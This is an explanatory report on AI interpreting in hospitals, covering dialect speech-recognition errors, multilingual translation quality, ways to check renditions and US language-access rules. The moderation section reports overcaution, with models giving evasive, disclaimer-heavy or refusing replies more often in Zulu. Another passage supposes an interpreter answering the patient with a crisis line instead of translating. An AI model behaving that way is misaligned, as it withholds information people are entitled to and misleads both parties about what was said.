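Results for languages such as Haitian Creole can go out of date quickly. In a 2024 study of discharge instructions, 33.3% of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole translations and 23.3% of Google Translate's had potentially significant errors, compared with 8.3% of professional translators' (Medical Xpress, 2024). In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 medical documents in eight languages. They found no significant loss of meaning in Haitian Creole or Tagalog compared with languages such as Spanish and Russian.

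Software, not people, rated these translations. A model translated each one back into English, and a program called LaBSE scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as the highest score. The low-resource languages averaged 0.952 and the high-resource languages 0.948. Anyaegbuna and colleagues didn't run a non-inferiority test, so these scores don't establish that the two groups are equal. When they used COMET to compare the translations with professional ones, the high-resource languages scored significantly higher (0.879 versus 0.837).

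A score for overall similarity can also miss one dangerously wrong word, and it doesn't measure what a patient would understand. The Tagalog translations kept 68% of the English medical terms, compared with 21% in Spanish. That may match how Tagalog speakers talk to their doctors, but researchers would need to ask them to find out. The documents were information sheets about cancer and vaccines, which are tidier than the notes doctors write for individual patients. The results are good evidence that the gap in formal written translation has shrunk since 2024, but weak evidence that an AI interpreter is equally safe in Spanish and Haitian Creole.

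### Dialects and accents

Interpreting a conversation also requires speech recognition, which can be much less accurate for some varieties of a language than for others. Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic for news and formal writing, but at home they speak dialects that differ from it and from one another. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 speech recognition models on both. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, had a word error rate of 11.5% on the standard language but 71.2% and 75.5% on two Iraqi dialects. No other model did better on either dialect.

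*Bulbul* (2026) separates the effect of dialect from that of accent. Models recognized formal Arabic far better than dialect, even when the formal Arabic had a regional accent, and the difference was largest for North African and Yemeni speakers. A hospital that tests its AI interpreter by having a bilingual doctor read formal Arabic aloud will therefore overestimate how well it works for patients who speak Algerian dialect.

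Even the newest commercial speech recognition systems make far more errors in some languages than in others. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven live systems on recorded speech in October and November. Most systems had error rates below 10% on European languages and Mandarin. Error rates on Emirati Arabic ranged from 48.8% to 61.8%, and every system got at least half the words wrong in 50 to 75% of the clips. The test used only 20 clips for each language or dialect. Arabic dialects also have no standard spelling, so some of the "errors" were probably correct words spelled differently from the reference transcript.

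Other tests give better results for dialects. In *Almieyar* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe had an error rate of 28.3% on Iraqi Arabic and a related dialect spoken in Iran, compared with 71% or more in *Arab Voices*. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested whether models understood speech, not whether they transcribed it exactly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% on both a Saudi and an Iraqi dialect, while open models, which anyone can download and run, struggled to reach 60%. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the dialect. But a model that scores well on understanding may still get drug names wrong. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that phones patients, reports that general-purpose Arabic speech recognition often gets more than 30% of the words in medication names wrong.

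That assistant also made errors in Spanish, a language with plenty of training data. Speech recognition transcribed "sí" (yes) as the letter C or as the English words "sea" or "see." A patient who agreed to an operation by saying "sí" might seem to have given no answer.

Deployers can cause a system to miss more speech by selecting only one of the languages a speaker uses. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in English and another language to imitate a speaker who switches languages. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a version of Whisper lost the non-English part in 86 to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33 to 46%. If a patient gives most of an answer in English and then describes her pain in Hindi, the system may leave out that description without any sign that something is missing.

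A system can also recognize the words but write them in the wrong script. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar, but Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Three systems wrote at least 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari, and Zoom's recognition system wrote 19 in Latin letters. The translation step might still work, but an Urdu speaker checking her words on the screen might be unable to read them.

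### Live speech in Nigerian languages

*NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-to-speech translation between English and several Nigerian languages. These languages are low-resource, even though Hausa has about 94 million speakers, Yorùbá 54 million and Igbo 34 million. The researchers recruited 284 people to read aloud sentences taken mostly from the news. For each language and direction, three bilingual raters scored translations of 100 recordings for meaning and pronunciation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

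The table compares Gemini 3.1, which translated directly from the audio, with a cascade. Both used the same Gemini voice.

| Language | Into English: Gemini 3.1 | Into English: cascade | From English: Gemini 3.1 | From English: cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 99.2 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 82.1 |
| Yorùbá | 93.2 | 74.7 | 94.0 | 76.0 |
| Igbo | 72.8 | 47.5 | 83.4 | 73.9 |

An English-speaking doctor who used Gemini with a Hausa-speaking patient would understand almost everything, at least if the patient spoke as clearly as someone reading the news. With an Igbo-speaking patient, the doctor would get noticeably worse translations than the patient would. A review that Kokorelias and colleagues cite found that errors generally increase when systems translate into English. That held for Igbo but not for Hausa, so a deployer can't tell which direction is weaker without testing both.

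Maltais and colleagues also found that an automatic score can hide a failure to translate. Before they gave it extra training, Meta's SeamlessM4T often left English sentences in English instead of translating them into Igbo or Yorùbá. It still scored 53.1 for Igbo on a version of COMET built for African languages, slightly more than the cascade, which did translate and scored 52.6. On a simpler measure that compares letters, SeamlessM4T scored 24.5 and the cascade 45.2. A hospital that relied on the COMET score could buy a system that often repeats the doctor's English to a patient who doesn't speak it.

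### How moderation varies across languages

Safety behavior also changes with the language. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive questions and statements to 15 language models in 13 languages from 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. The topics were politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally dangerous subjects. The researchers counted open refusals separately from what they call soft moderation, which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and referrals to a helpline.

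Models moderated 33.8% of their replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. German had the highest rate of open refusals, at 13.3%. Zulu had the highest rate of soft moderation, at 24.9%, compared with 14.3% in German. If an AI interpreter behaved the same way, the Zulu speaker would probably be worse off, because an evasive translation is harder to notice than an open refusal.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the language. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 38.4% of its replies, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4.1. The rate also varied with the user's location. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of its replies to a set of German political statements when the researchers connected from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

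The Zulu figure may partly reflect the models' poor grasp of Zulu. Lipphardt and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as soft moderation, so a model that misunderstood a question could appear to be avoiding it. They suggest that models have seen too little Zulu to judge what is offensive and so respond cautiously. Soft moderation is also hard to count. Of the three programs used to detect it, one found it in 53.9% of replies and the other two in about 16%. The first program counted polite disagreement with a hateful statement as moderation, which is reasonable for a chatbot but has no clear equivalent in interpreting.

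In the study of medical documents, a content filter stopped Kimi K2 from producing two of its 176 translations. Anyaegbuna and colleagues think the filter reacted to words for body parts or diseases. The other three models completed all their translations. Two failures are too few to compare languages, but they show that a filter can block ordinary information for patients.

### Does safety training carry over from English?

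Developers do much of their safety training in English and hope that the model will behave the same way in other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether it does, using 12 European languages. Training a model in English to refuse harmful requests wasn't enough to make it safe in the others, even for the same kinds of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without reducing the model's general knowledge.

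How well safety training carries over to other languages depends on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained two small models on safety in high-resource languages only, then tested them with harmful requests in a wider range of languages. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the requests, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 5.9%. In another test, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 23.4%.

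These results seem to conflict with the ones for Zulu, since low-resource languages apparently get too little safety behaviour in some studies and too much in others. Both can be true if the model is worse at telling harmful and harmless sentences apart. It would then answer some requests that it should refuse and avoid some that it should answer. Researchers have studied the first error more than the second in these languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety training in 60 languages, notes that one multilingual test of wrongly refused requests leaves out low-resource languages.

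### Two languages in one conversation

A chatbot usually deals with one person in one language, but an AI interpreter has to handle two people who speak different languages. The moderation and training studies tested how models reply to users, not how they interpret, so we can only infer how their findings apply to a live conversation.

Suppose an English-speaking nurse asks a Somali-speaking patient, "Have you thought about killing yourself?" The patient answers with a Somali expression for wanting to die. A filter that detects dangerous language better in English might block the nurse's question but let the patient's answer through. A different filter might let through every question but block some of his answers. In either case, the nurse and patient would have different ideas of what they had discussed. In the earlier Slavic examples, a filter blocked a sentence in one target language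 but not in another, which shows that this kind of imbalance can happen in translation.

A model trained as a chatbot might also respond to the patient instead of interpreting for him. If it gave a crisis line number, for example, the nurse could think the patient had said it.

Some deployers may want software that alerts staff when a patient mentions suicide. It could check either the patient's original words or the English rendition. If it checks the original words, it has to understand the patient's language and dialect. If it checks the rendition, it can work only on what the translation has kept:

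chance of an alert = chance that the rendition keeps the meaning × chance that the alert recognizes it in English

Suppose the alert recognizes 90% of suicidal statements in English. If the AI interpreter keeps the meaning of 98% of those made in Spanish but only 70% of those made in Somali, staff would get an alert for about 88% of the Spanish statements and 63% of the Somali ones. These numbers are invented, but a deployer could measure the real ones by asking native speakers how their communities talk about suicide and playing those phrases through the whole system. A test that used only translations of standard English phrases would miss the indirect expressions that are hardest to recognize.

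An alert can be useful even if it misses some patients, as long as staff don't assume a patient is safe because no alert appeared. It should appear alongside the rendition instead of replacing it, because the nurse needs to know what the patient said, including any reason he gave or plan he described.

### Why the people with the fewest interpreters may get the worst software

In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) argues that the people who depend most on language services face the greatest risk of miscommunication from AI. The article is an opinion piece without new data, but the Seattle study shows one way this happens. The hospital tried to improve its software by giving it documents that professionals had already translated. It had 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, but it couldn't do this for Somali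 because the vendor didn't offer the option.

A shortage of human translators can therefore also hold back the software. Hospitals with few translators in a language produce few translated documents for developers to train on, and have fewer people who can test the software. Anyaegbuna and colleagues relied on automatic scores partly because bilingual experts are scarce in low-resource languages, but the Igbo results show that these scores can fail in those languages too.

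More training material doesn't always help, though. In a small comparison at the Seattle hospital, the extra documents improved the Vietnamese translations but not the Spanish or Chinese ones, so the hospital used the standard software for those two languages.

Overall error rates can hide the problem from a deployer. Suppose 95% of a hospital's translated sections are in Spanish and 5% are in Somali, and the software makes serious errors at the rates that Martos and colleagues found:

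0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 92% ≈ 11%

An overall error rate of 11% would look fairly close to the 7% for professional translators in Spanish, but it would not describe the error rate for either Spanish-speaking or Somali-speaking patients. The hospital could halve the overall rate by cutting the Spanish error rate to about 1%, without improving a single Somali translation.

Without machine translation, many patients would get no translation. In UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong, who worked on the study with Kong, cites research that found professional translations of care plans in fewer than 30% of outpatient settings. In another study, only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Khoong argues that the risk of a bad translation should be compared with the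 risk of giving people English instructions they can't read.

That argument is strong for Spanish, where the software made no more serious errors than the professionals did, but much weaker for Somali. A mother who receives a page in English knows she doesn't understand it and may ask someone to read it to her, whereas a fluent Somali page with the wrong instruction gives her no reason to ask. The choice is less stark in conversation, because staff can often reach a human interpreter by phone if they are willing to wait, although the wait may be longer for a less common language.

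For written text, software can at least help the few available translators work faster. Brewster and colleagues had professionals correct GPT-4o's translations instead of translating from scratch. In Somali this took an average of 3.9 minutes per text instead of 21, and the corrected versions had about the same overall quality as fully human ones, although the linguists found them somewhat less complete and fluent. In Armenian the drafts needed so many corrections that the professionals saved little or no time. Correcting a live conversation this way would delay every reply, but a hospital could have translators prepare the questions its staff ask most often and use the AI interpreter for the rest.

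## How can someone who speaks only one of the languages check the exchange?

A doctor who doesn't speak Spanish can check a Spanish translation by having software translate it back into English, score it, or look for differences from the original. The doctor can also ask the patient what she understood. These checks catch different errors, and some raise people's confidence in judging the translation more than their accuracy.

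### Translating the rendition back

People who speak only one of the languages can most readily check a translation by having it translated back into their own, partly because many translation apps can reverse direction with one tap. Suppose a doctor says "Take one pill twice a day," and the Spanish comes back into English as "Take two pills once a day." The doctor knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the instruction. Back-translation can also expose a mishearing, because speakers compare the result with what they meant, not with the software's transcript. If speech recognition turned a patient's "sesenta" (sixty) into "setenta" (seventy), the back-translation into Spanish would contain "setenta," and she could object.

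The return trip can also make a correct rendition look wrong, as may have happened with the Kentucky driver's screenshots. It is more dangerous when a bad rendition comes back looking perfect. If the software translates "Break a leg!" literally into Spanish and then literally back into English, the speaker sees the original phrase and assumes the Spanish was right. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites early research in which the idiom "tit for tat" came back intact after a bad translation.

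Back-translation is more likely to hide errors when the same model translates in both directions. A model that wrongly links an English word to a Spanish one will probably make the same mistake in reverse. It may also replace a strange instruction with a familiar one, so that a tablet "every eighty hours" in the Spanish comes back as "every eight hours." If the model can still see the earlier conversation, it may copy the doctor's original sentence instead of translating the Spanish. A deployer should run the back-translation separately, without access to the original, and preferably with a different company's model.

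Oksanen tested how often back-translation hides errors, using 5,332 passages from operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages. Each passage had one planted error, such as 300 hours instead of 30 or "should" instead of "must." A small language model, EuroLLM, translated the passages back into English. Excluding passages that had lost a condition such as "after cleaning," the error was still visible in 87% of cases. After Oksanen trained the model on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer, this fell to 67%. For weakened obligations, it fell from 94% to 30%.

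The trained model had learned the manufacturer's standard English sentences, and it often wrote the standard sentence instead of translating the faulty one in front of it. Its score on COMET, an automatic quality measure, still rose from 80.0 to 84.9. The study used written manuals and a very small model, so the percentages don't apply to a clinic. But a hospital that trained a back-translator on its own discharge instructions could also get better scores and see fewer of the errors.

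### AskQE: comparing answers instead of sentences

A busy doctor who skims a back-translation may see what she expects to see. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a method that breaks the comparison into small questions. If a question has different answers in the original and the back-translation, the translation may be wrong.

Suppose a doctor says, "Take one tablet every eight hours with food. If you get a rash, stop taking it." The Spanish rendition wrongly tells the patient to keep taking it. AskQE would check the rendition in six steps:

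1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English, such as "The patient should take one tablet every eight hours."
2. A second program discards any listed fact that contradicts the English.
3. A language model uses the English and the remaining facts to write questions.
4. Translation software puts the Spanish back into English: "Take one tablet every eight hours with food. If you get a rash, keep taking it."
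5. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
6. A program compares the two answers.

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should the patient take each time? | One | One | 1 |
| How often? | Every eight hours | Every eight hours | 1 |
| With what? | Food | Food | 1 |
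| What should the patient do about a rash? | Stop taking it | Keep taking it | 0.67 |

The similarity here is a common measure called word-level F1. For two answers of equal length, it is the share of words they have in common, and "stop taking it" and "keep taking it" share two words out of three. The AskQE score is the average:

score = sum of the similarities ÷ number of questions = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.92

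The dangerous reversal barely lowered the score. In Ki and colleagues' tests, translations with nothing worse than a misspelling averaged about 0.82. A doctor who saw the last row of the table would stop the conversation, but the score alone would be reassuring.

The researchers first tested AskQE on COVID-19 information in five languages, with errors planted in professional translations. It gave its lowest scores, about 0.50 on average, to translations with altered meanings. They then tested it on biomedical translations with naturally occurring errors. A program accepted or rejected each translation based on its AskQE score, and its decisions matched professional translators' judgments in 75.8% of cases. The match was 68.9% for a simple similarity score between the original and the back-translation, and 60 to 64% for the established quality estimation programs. No doctors or patients took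 part in the tests. AskQE also had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small," so it could miss the difference between pain and severe pain.

AskQE can't detect an error that disappears in back-translation. To measure how often this happens, Ki and colleagues used Google Translate to put the faulty translations back into English, then asked GPT-4 whether each serious planted error was still identifiable. The error was still identifiable in 87.8% of harmful additions, 86.6% of omissions and 90.2% of altered meanings, so back-translation would hide about 12% of serious errors.

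The figure for an AI interpreter could well be higher. GPT-4 was given the correct translation alongside the faulty one, which made errors easier to find. The test also used professional translations in which another model had planted errors. Google Translate only translated the text back into the original language, so the test didn't cover the riskiest arrangement, in which one system translates in both directions.

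### What people do with the feedback

A check is useful only if it leads people to better decisions. In an early test, back-translation mainly made people more confident. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had 52 English speakers write requests, such as a note to a hotel, for translation into Czech or Estonian. Participants rated their confidence at 4.15 out of 5 when back-translation was their only aid, and at 2.84 when their only aid was a program that highlighted doubtful words. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the overall quality of the two sets of translations almost the same, at 4.24 and 4.13.

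The results were more encouraging when people had to decide whether a finished translation was safe to use. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, which Google Translate had put into Chinese, and said whether they would give each translation to a patient. After a first round without help, 35 physicians saw back-translations and 30 saw a label from a quality estimation program, such as "The translation retains most of the meaning of the source."

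The physicians with labels made better decisions overall when the researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence in it. But those with back-translations were better at detecting the most harmful errors, and the labels help explain why. Bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the translations posed at least a moderate clinical risk. The program gave only two of these its lowest label. It labeled five as keeping most of the meaning and two as consistent with the original.

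Ki, Duh and Carpuat later compared four kinds of feedback. Their *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) describes an experiment with 73 people in the United States who were fluent in English and knew little Spanish. Participants imagined passing COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbor. They saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations, half of them safe to share and half in need of a bilingual reviewer. For each one, they first decided without help and then decided again with one kind of feedback, which stayed the same throughout:

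- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish, with colors for severity.
- An explanation, written by the language model Llama 3, assessed the translation in a few sentences.
- A back-translation came from Google Translate.
- A question-and-answer table came from AskQE.

The table shows participants' decisions after the feedback. The confidence score runs from −1 to 1. Right decisions raise it and wrong ones lower it, in proportion to how sure the participant was.

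| Feedback | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 0.24 |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 0.35 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 0.39 |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.49 |

Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Every kind of feedback except highlights significantly improved participants' initial decisions. The question-and-answer table beat both highlights and explanations, but its lead over back-translation was small enough to be chance. The table group had a better confidence score than the highlights group before seeing any feedback (0.28 against 0.16), so the feedback can't account for the whole gap between the two groups.

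Explanations were the most likely to make people abandon a correct decision, which Ki and colleagues call over-reliance. Participants still rated them as helpful as the tables, at 4.39 out of 5. The reader can't tell whether a fluent explanation is right, just as they can't with a fluent translation. The table and the back-translation instead give people two pieces of English and let them judge for themselves.

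Even with the best feedback, people made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time. In every group except the one given explanations, they were significantly better at recognizing good translations than bad ones, although recognizing bad ones matters more in a hospital. Participants could also concentrate on written sentences, whereas a doctor in a consultation would have to check the translation while examining a patient.

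Training may help a little. In the museum study of translated messages, Xiao and colleagues found that simply experiencing the consequences of a mistranslation made people reconsider how much they would rely on translations in future. Hospital staff could do a similar exercise before they first use an AI interpreter.

### Scores, highlighted words and a second model

Quality estimation is fast enough to score every rendition in the background, with a warning shown only when the score is low. In a cascade, however, it usually compares the rendition with the transcript, so it can't detect a mishearing. If the patient said "sesenta" (sixty) but the transcript has "setenta" and the rendition has "seventy," the translation deserves a high score even though the number is wrong.

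These programs have also been weak at catching errors in small words that reverse a meaning. Oksanen cites a 2021 competition to detect critical errors, including removed negations and wrong numbers. The best system's verdicts for English into German had a correlation of only 0.55 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Newer programs are better, but a deployer should still test them on negations and doses.

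Highlighting shows people where a problem might be, but a speaker can't read the highlighted words, and participants in the neighbor experiment found highlights the most mentally demanding kind of feedback. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested the listener's side of the exchange, where people can read the translation. Forty-five people, whose French ranged from basic to fluent, were given French recordings and Whisper's English translations. They chose which sentences a professional should retranslate so that a program could answer a question about the passage. They earned points when the program answered correctly, but each extra sentence they sent back reduced the points they earned.

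| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights led to the most correct answers and the fewest points, because people tended to send back whatever was highlighted. The highlights were better than a live system could provide, since the program that made them had a correct English version of each passage. The transcript helped people with intermediate French most. People with basic French did slightly worse with it than without help (60.9% against 63.8%), and they barely learned to recognize errors with practice. Each combination of help and French ability had only four to seven people, so these smaller differences are uncertain. Still, a transcript is unlikely to help a listener who can't read any of it.

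A second model can read the original and the translation together and report any differences. Oksanen trained another copy of EuroLLM to do this, using examples with and without planted errors. Before training, it detected 22% of the errors in the test (again leaving aside lost conditions). After training, it detected 90%, including 98% of removed negations but only 62% of wrong units. It flagged just 3.4% of the manufacturer's unaltered translations, but most of the flags in a Finnish sample that Oksanen examined were false alarms caused by normal differences between the languages.

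A simple program that compared numbers and units caught the changes that the trained model missed, although it also flagged harmless differences in how languages write large numbers. An AI interpreter could help people make the same comparison by showing doses, dates and times as digits on a screen that both speakers can see. A patient who said "sesenta" (sixty) could then see that "70 mg" is wrong without knowing any English.

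A second model used to check the interpreting model can catch only the errors it doesn't share. If the first model makes ten serious errors and the second makes the same mistake in four of those cases, the second can catch at most six. To catch mishearings, it has to work from the recording instead of the transcript.

### Asking the listener to repeat the message

Doctors often use teach-back, which needs no extra software: they ask patients to explain an instruction in their own words. A doctor might ask, "How will you take these tablets when you get home?" If the patient answers "Two in the morning" and the instruction was different, the doctor learns that something went wrong, whether it was a mishearing, a mistranslation or a misunderstanding that would have happened in any language.

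A patient who has misunderstood the doctor may still answer yes to "Do you understand?" Asking for an exact repetition is also risky, because the interpreter may translate the patient's words back into the doctor's original sentence and hide the error, as a back-translation can. This is less likely if the patient explains the message in their own words. But the explanation still passes through the same system, so a doctor who hears something strange should ask again in a different way before concluding that the patient is confused.

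Teach-back works in the other direction too. The doctor can say, "You think you took no more than sixty milligrams yesterday, but you aren't certain. Is that right?" The patient hears this in Spanish and can correct the number or the degree of doubt.

*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a scripted version of this idea. In the study, 174 people recorded short requests in English about health or everyday matters, and one of four systems translated each recording into Portuguese text. A Portuguese speaker then answered up to ten questions about the message, and a bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation. The English speakers rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and how willing they were to use it, first without help and then after seeing these results.

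On a five-point scale, the average rating fell from 4.06 to 3.87 among white Americans, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black Americans and from 3.76 to 3.35 among native Hindi speakers. The ratings also became more spread out, which suggests that people were distinguishing better between good and bad translations. The speaker's final rating had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of questions the listener got right, 0.56 with the bilingual person's overall score and 0.49 or less with the automatic metrics. Some correlation with the listener's results was inevitable because speakers had just seen them, but speakers had also seen the bilingual person's score, and it mattered less to them.

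People in the study read from a script in a quiet place, the listeners read text, and the speakers saw the results about six days later on average, so these were not live conversations. A clinic that needs an AI interpreter also has no bilingual person to mark the answers. The study is good evidence that speakers value knowing what the listener understood, but it doesn't measure how many errors a doctor would catch by using teach-back through an AI interpreter.

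### An interpreter that admits doubt

All of these checks look for errors after the interpreter has translated. Human interpreters prevent some errors by asking for clarification, warning listeners or stopping instead of guessing. Sperber and colleagues add that conference interpreters simplify minor details they are unsure of, and that if they miss something important and can't ask the speaker, they admit it.

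An AI interpreter for a clinic or a court should leave out the simplifying but could copy the rest. It might ask the patient in Spanish, "Did you say sixty or seventy milligrams?" and tell the doctor in English that it is checking a number. It would interrupt only when there was a reason to, and the question would go to the person who knows the answer.

It is difficult for a system to detect when it is likely to be wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and a low probability can indicate uncertainty. Zouhar and colleagues tested a program that highlights possible errors, relying mainly on these probabilities. On a scale where 1 means finding every bad word and flagging no good ones, the program scored 0.37 for Estonian, 0.32 for a weak Czech translation system and 0.14 for the strongest Czech one. The researchers suggest that word probabilities may contain too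 little information about serious errors such as wrong names and numbers. The systems date from 2021, but the problem remains because "seventy milligrams" is as likely a phrase as "sixty milligrams."

Sperber and colleagues note that researchers have worked on training language models to say when they don't know an answer, but have hardly explored this in speech translation. A deployer can test whether an interpreter admits what it missed without knowing how the model works. Staff could play recordings in which a cough covers the dose or the name of the drug, and count how often the interpreter asks what was said, leaves a gap or guesses.

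### What false alarms do to a consultation

Suppose a consultation has 200 utterances, and the AI interpreter makes a serious error in 10 of them. An automatic check catches 80% of serious errors, but also flags 10% of sound renditions:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- false alerts: 190 × 0.10 = 19
- missed errors: 10 − 8 = 2

The doctor gets 27 alerts, and only 30% of them are right. If each one takes 20 seconds to resolve, they add nine minutes to the appointment. The doctor may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, and would then miss the errors they correctly flag. Two other errors trigger no alert, so the doctor may assume those renditions are correct. The 173 renditions without an alert have an error rate of about 1.2%, compared with 5% overall, but one of the two missed errors could be in the dose.

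The table shows how the result changes with the interpreter and the check. The figures are invented, and the fractions are averages over many consultations.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Missed errors | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 serious errors, 10% of sound renditions flagged | 8 | 19 | 2 | 30% |
| 2 serious errors, same check | 1.6 | 19.8 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 10 serious errors, 1% of sound renditions flagged | 8 | 1.9 | 2 | 81% |
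| Same check as in the first row, used only on 40 critical utterances containing 8 of the 10 errors | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 67% |

As the interpreter makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alerts are false, even though the check works as well as before. So a vendor's claim that a check "catches 80% of errors" means little without the false alarm rate and the number of errors there were to find. Reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make the alerts far more useful than catching slightly more of the errors would.

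A deployer can also limit the check to utterances about doses, allergies, emergency symptoms and consent. In the last row, the doctor sees about 10 alerts instead of 27, and two thirds of them are correct. However, two errors occur in utterances that are not checked. That would be a reasonable trade-off if the errors concerned the weather or parking, but the software that decides which utterances are critical can also make mistakes.

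### Who can use each check, and when

Most of these studies helped English speakers check translations. The physicians checked instructions for Chinese patients, and the participants in the neighbor experiment checked messages for someone who read Spanish. A hospital that copied these designs would help doctors check how their own words were translated, but patients would have no way to do the same. An error in translating a patient's account of her symptoms can be just as harmful.

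Each check also suits a different person in the conversation:

| Check | Person speaking | Person listening | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Can compare it with what they meant | Little help | Live, for important statements |
| Quality score or second model | Can repeat a flagged statement | Can ask for a repetition | Live in the background, or afterwards |
| Highlighted words | Can't read them | Can ask about a doubtful word | Live, on a screen |
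| Question-and-answer table | Can compare two sets of answers | Needs a different design | Prepared text, or afterwards |
| Teach-back | Learns what the listener understood | Can reveal a misunderstanding | Live |
| Interpreter's own question | Can settle the doubt | Learns that something is uncertain | Live |

Ki and colleagues note that back-translation doesn't help a person who reads only the target language, because it puts the message into a language they can't read. So a patient who speaks Spanish needs a back-translation of her own words into Spanish, on a screen that faces her or through a speaker if she can't read it easily. She also needs a way to reject a translation before the doctor acts on it, such as a large button that alerts them both that the last sentence was wrong. Otherwise, she may have to report the error through the same system that made it. The emergency text service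 in Ohio doesn't show callers the translation.

Delay limits which checks are practical in a live conversation. If each back-translation took four seconds to hear, checking 200 utterances would add more than 13 minutes. Back-translation also fits badly with simultaneous interpreting, because it would arrive after the speaker had started the next sentence. AskQE is slower still, taking about an hour and a half to process 971 sentences on the researchers' hardware, or roughly six seconds each. Faster computers would reduce that time, but someone would still have to read the answers.

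In a live consultation, it is therefore sensible to show numbers as digits on a shared screen, use teach-back for instructions, and back-translate the few statements on which treatment or consent depends. A second model could run in the background, set to raise few false alarms. If the hospital has kept the original audio and the renditions, the slower checks can cover the whole conversation afterwards, and a bilingual reviewer can examine whatever they flag. The review should happen within hours, so that if the interpreter told a patient to keep taking a tablet despite a rash, a nurse with a human interpreter may still reach her before the next dose.

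## What do the rules require, and when must a human interpreter step in?

Rules for hospitals and courts focus on who interprets, because a reviewer who finds an error the next day can still correct a dose but can't undo an operation or a guilty plea. Officials wrote most of these rules with documents and human interpreters in mind, so it isn't always clear how they apply to software that translates live speech.

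### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination based on national origin in health programs that receive federal money. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201), the regulation that details the language duties, requires hospitals, clinics and insurers to provide language help that is free, accurate and timely, and that protects patients' privacy and their ability to make their own decisions. When a patient needs an interpreter, the hospital must offer a qualified one, though the patient may decline.

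A separate paragraph deals with machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the output in any of these situations:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Most medical conversations would meet at least one of these tests.

To be qualified under the eCFR's *Definitions*, an interpreter must have proven proficiency in both languages, be able to interpret accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The interpreter must work without changing, omitting or adding anything, while "preserving the tone, sentiment, and emotional level of the original oral statement."

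If a patient shouts that she is terrified, an interpreter who calmly reports that she is "a little concerned" breaks the rule, even though the doctor learns that she is worried. The duty applies to qualified interpreters and not directly to software, but it is the closest thing to a legal standard for how an AI interpreter should handle tone. A cascade that passes on only text would struggle to meet that standard, and a hospital that told its system to keep everyone polite would be instructing it to violate the standard. The rule doesn't specify how to measure emotional level, and the usual translation scores barely reflect it.

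### Does the rule reach live speech?

The definition of machine translation covers "text-based" automated translation, "sometimes with an option for audio input or output." A cascade fits this definition, but a speech-to-speech model may not, because it can work without any text. A patient's protection could then depend on whether the software made a transcript that she never saw, which would be strange.

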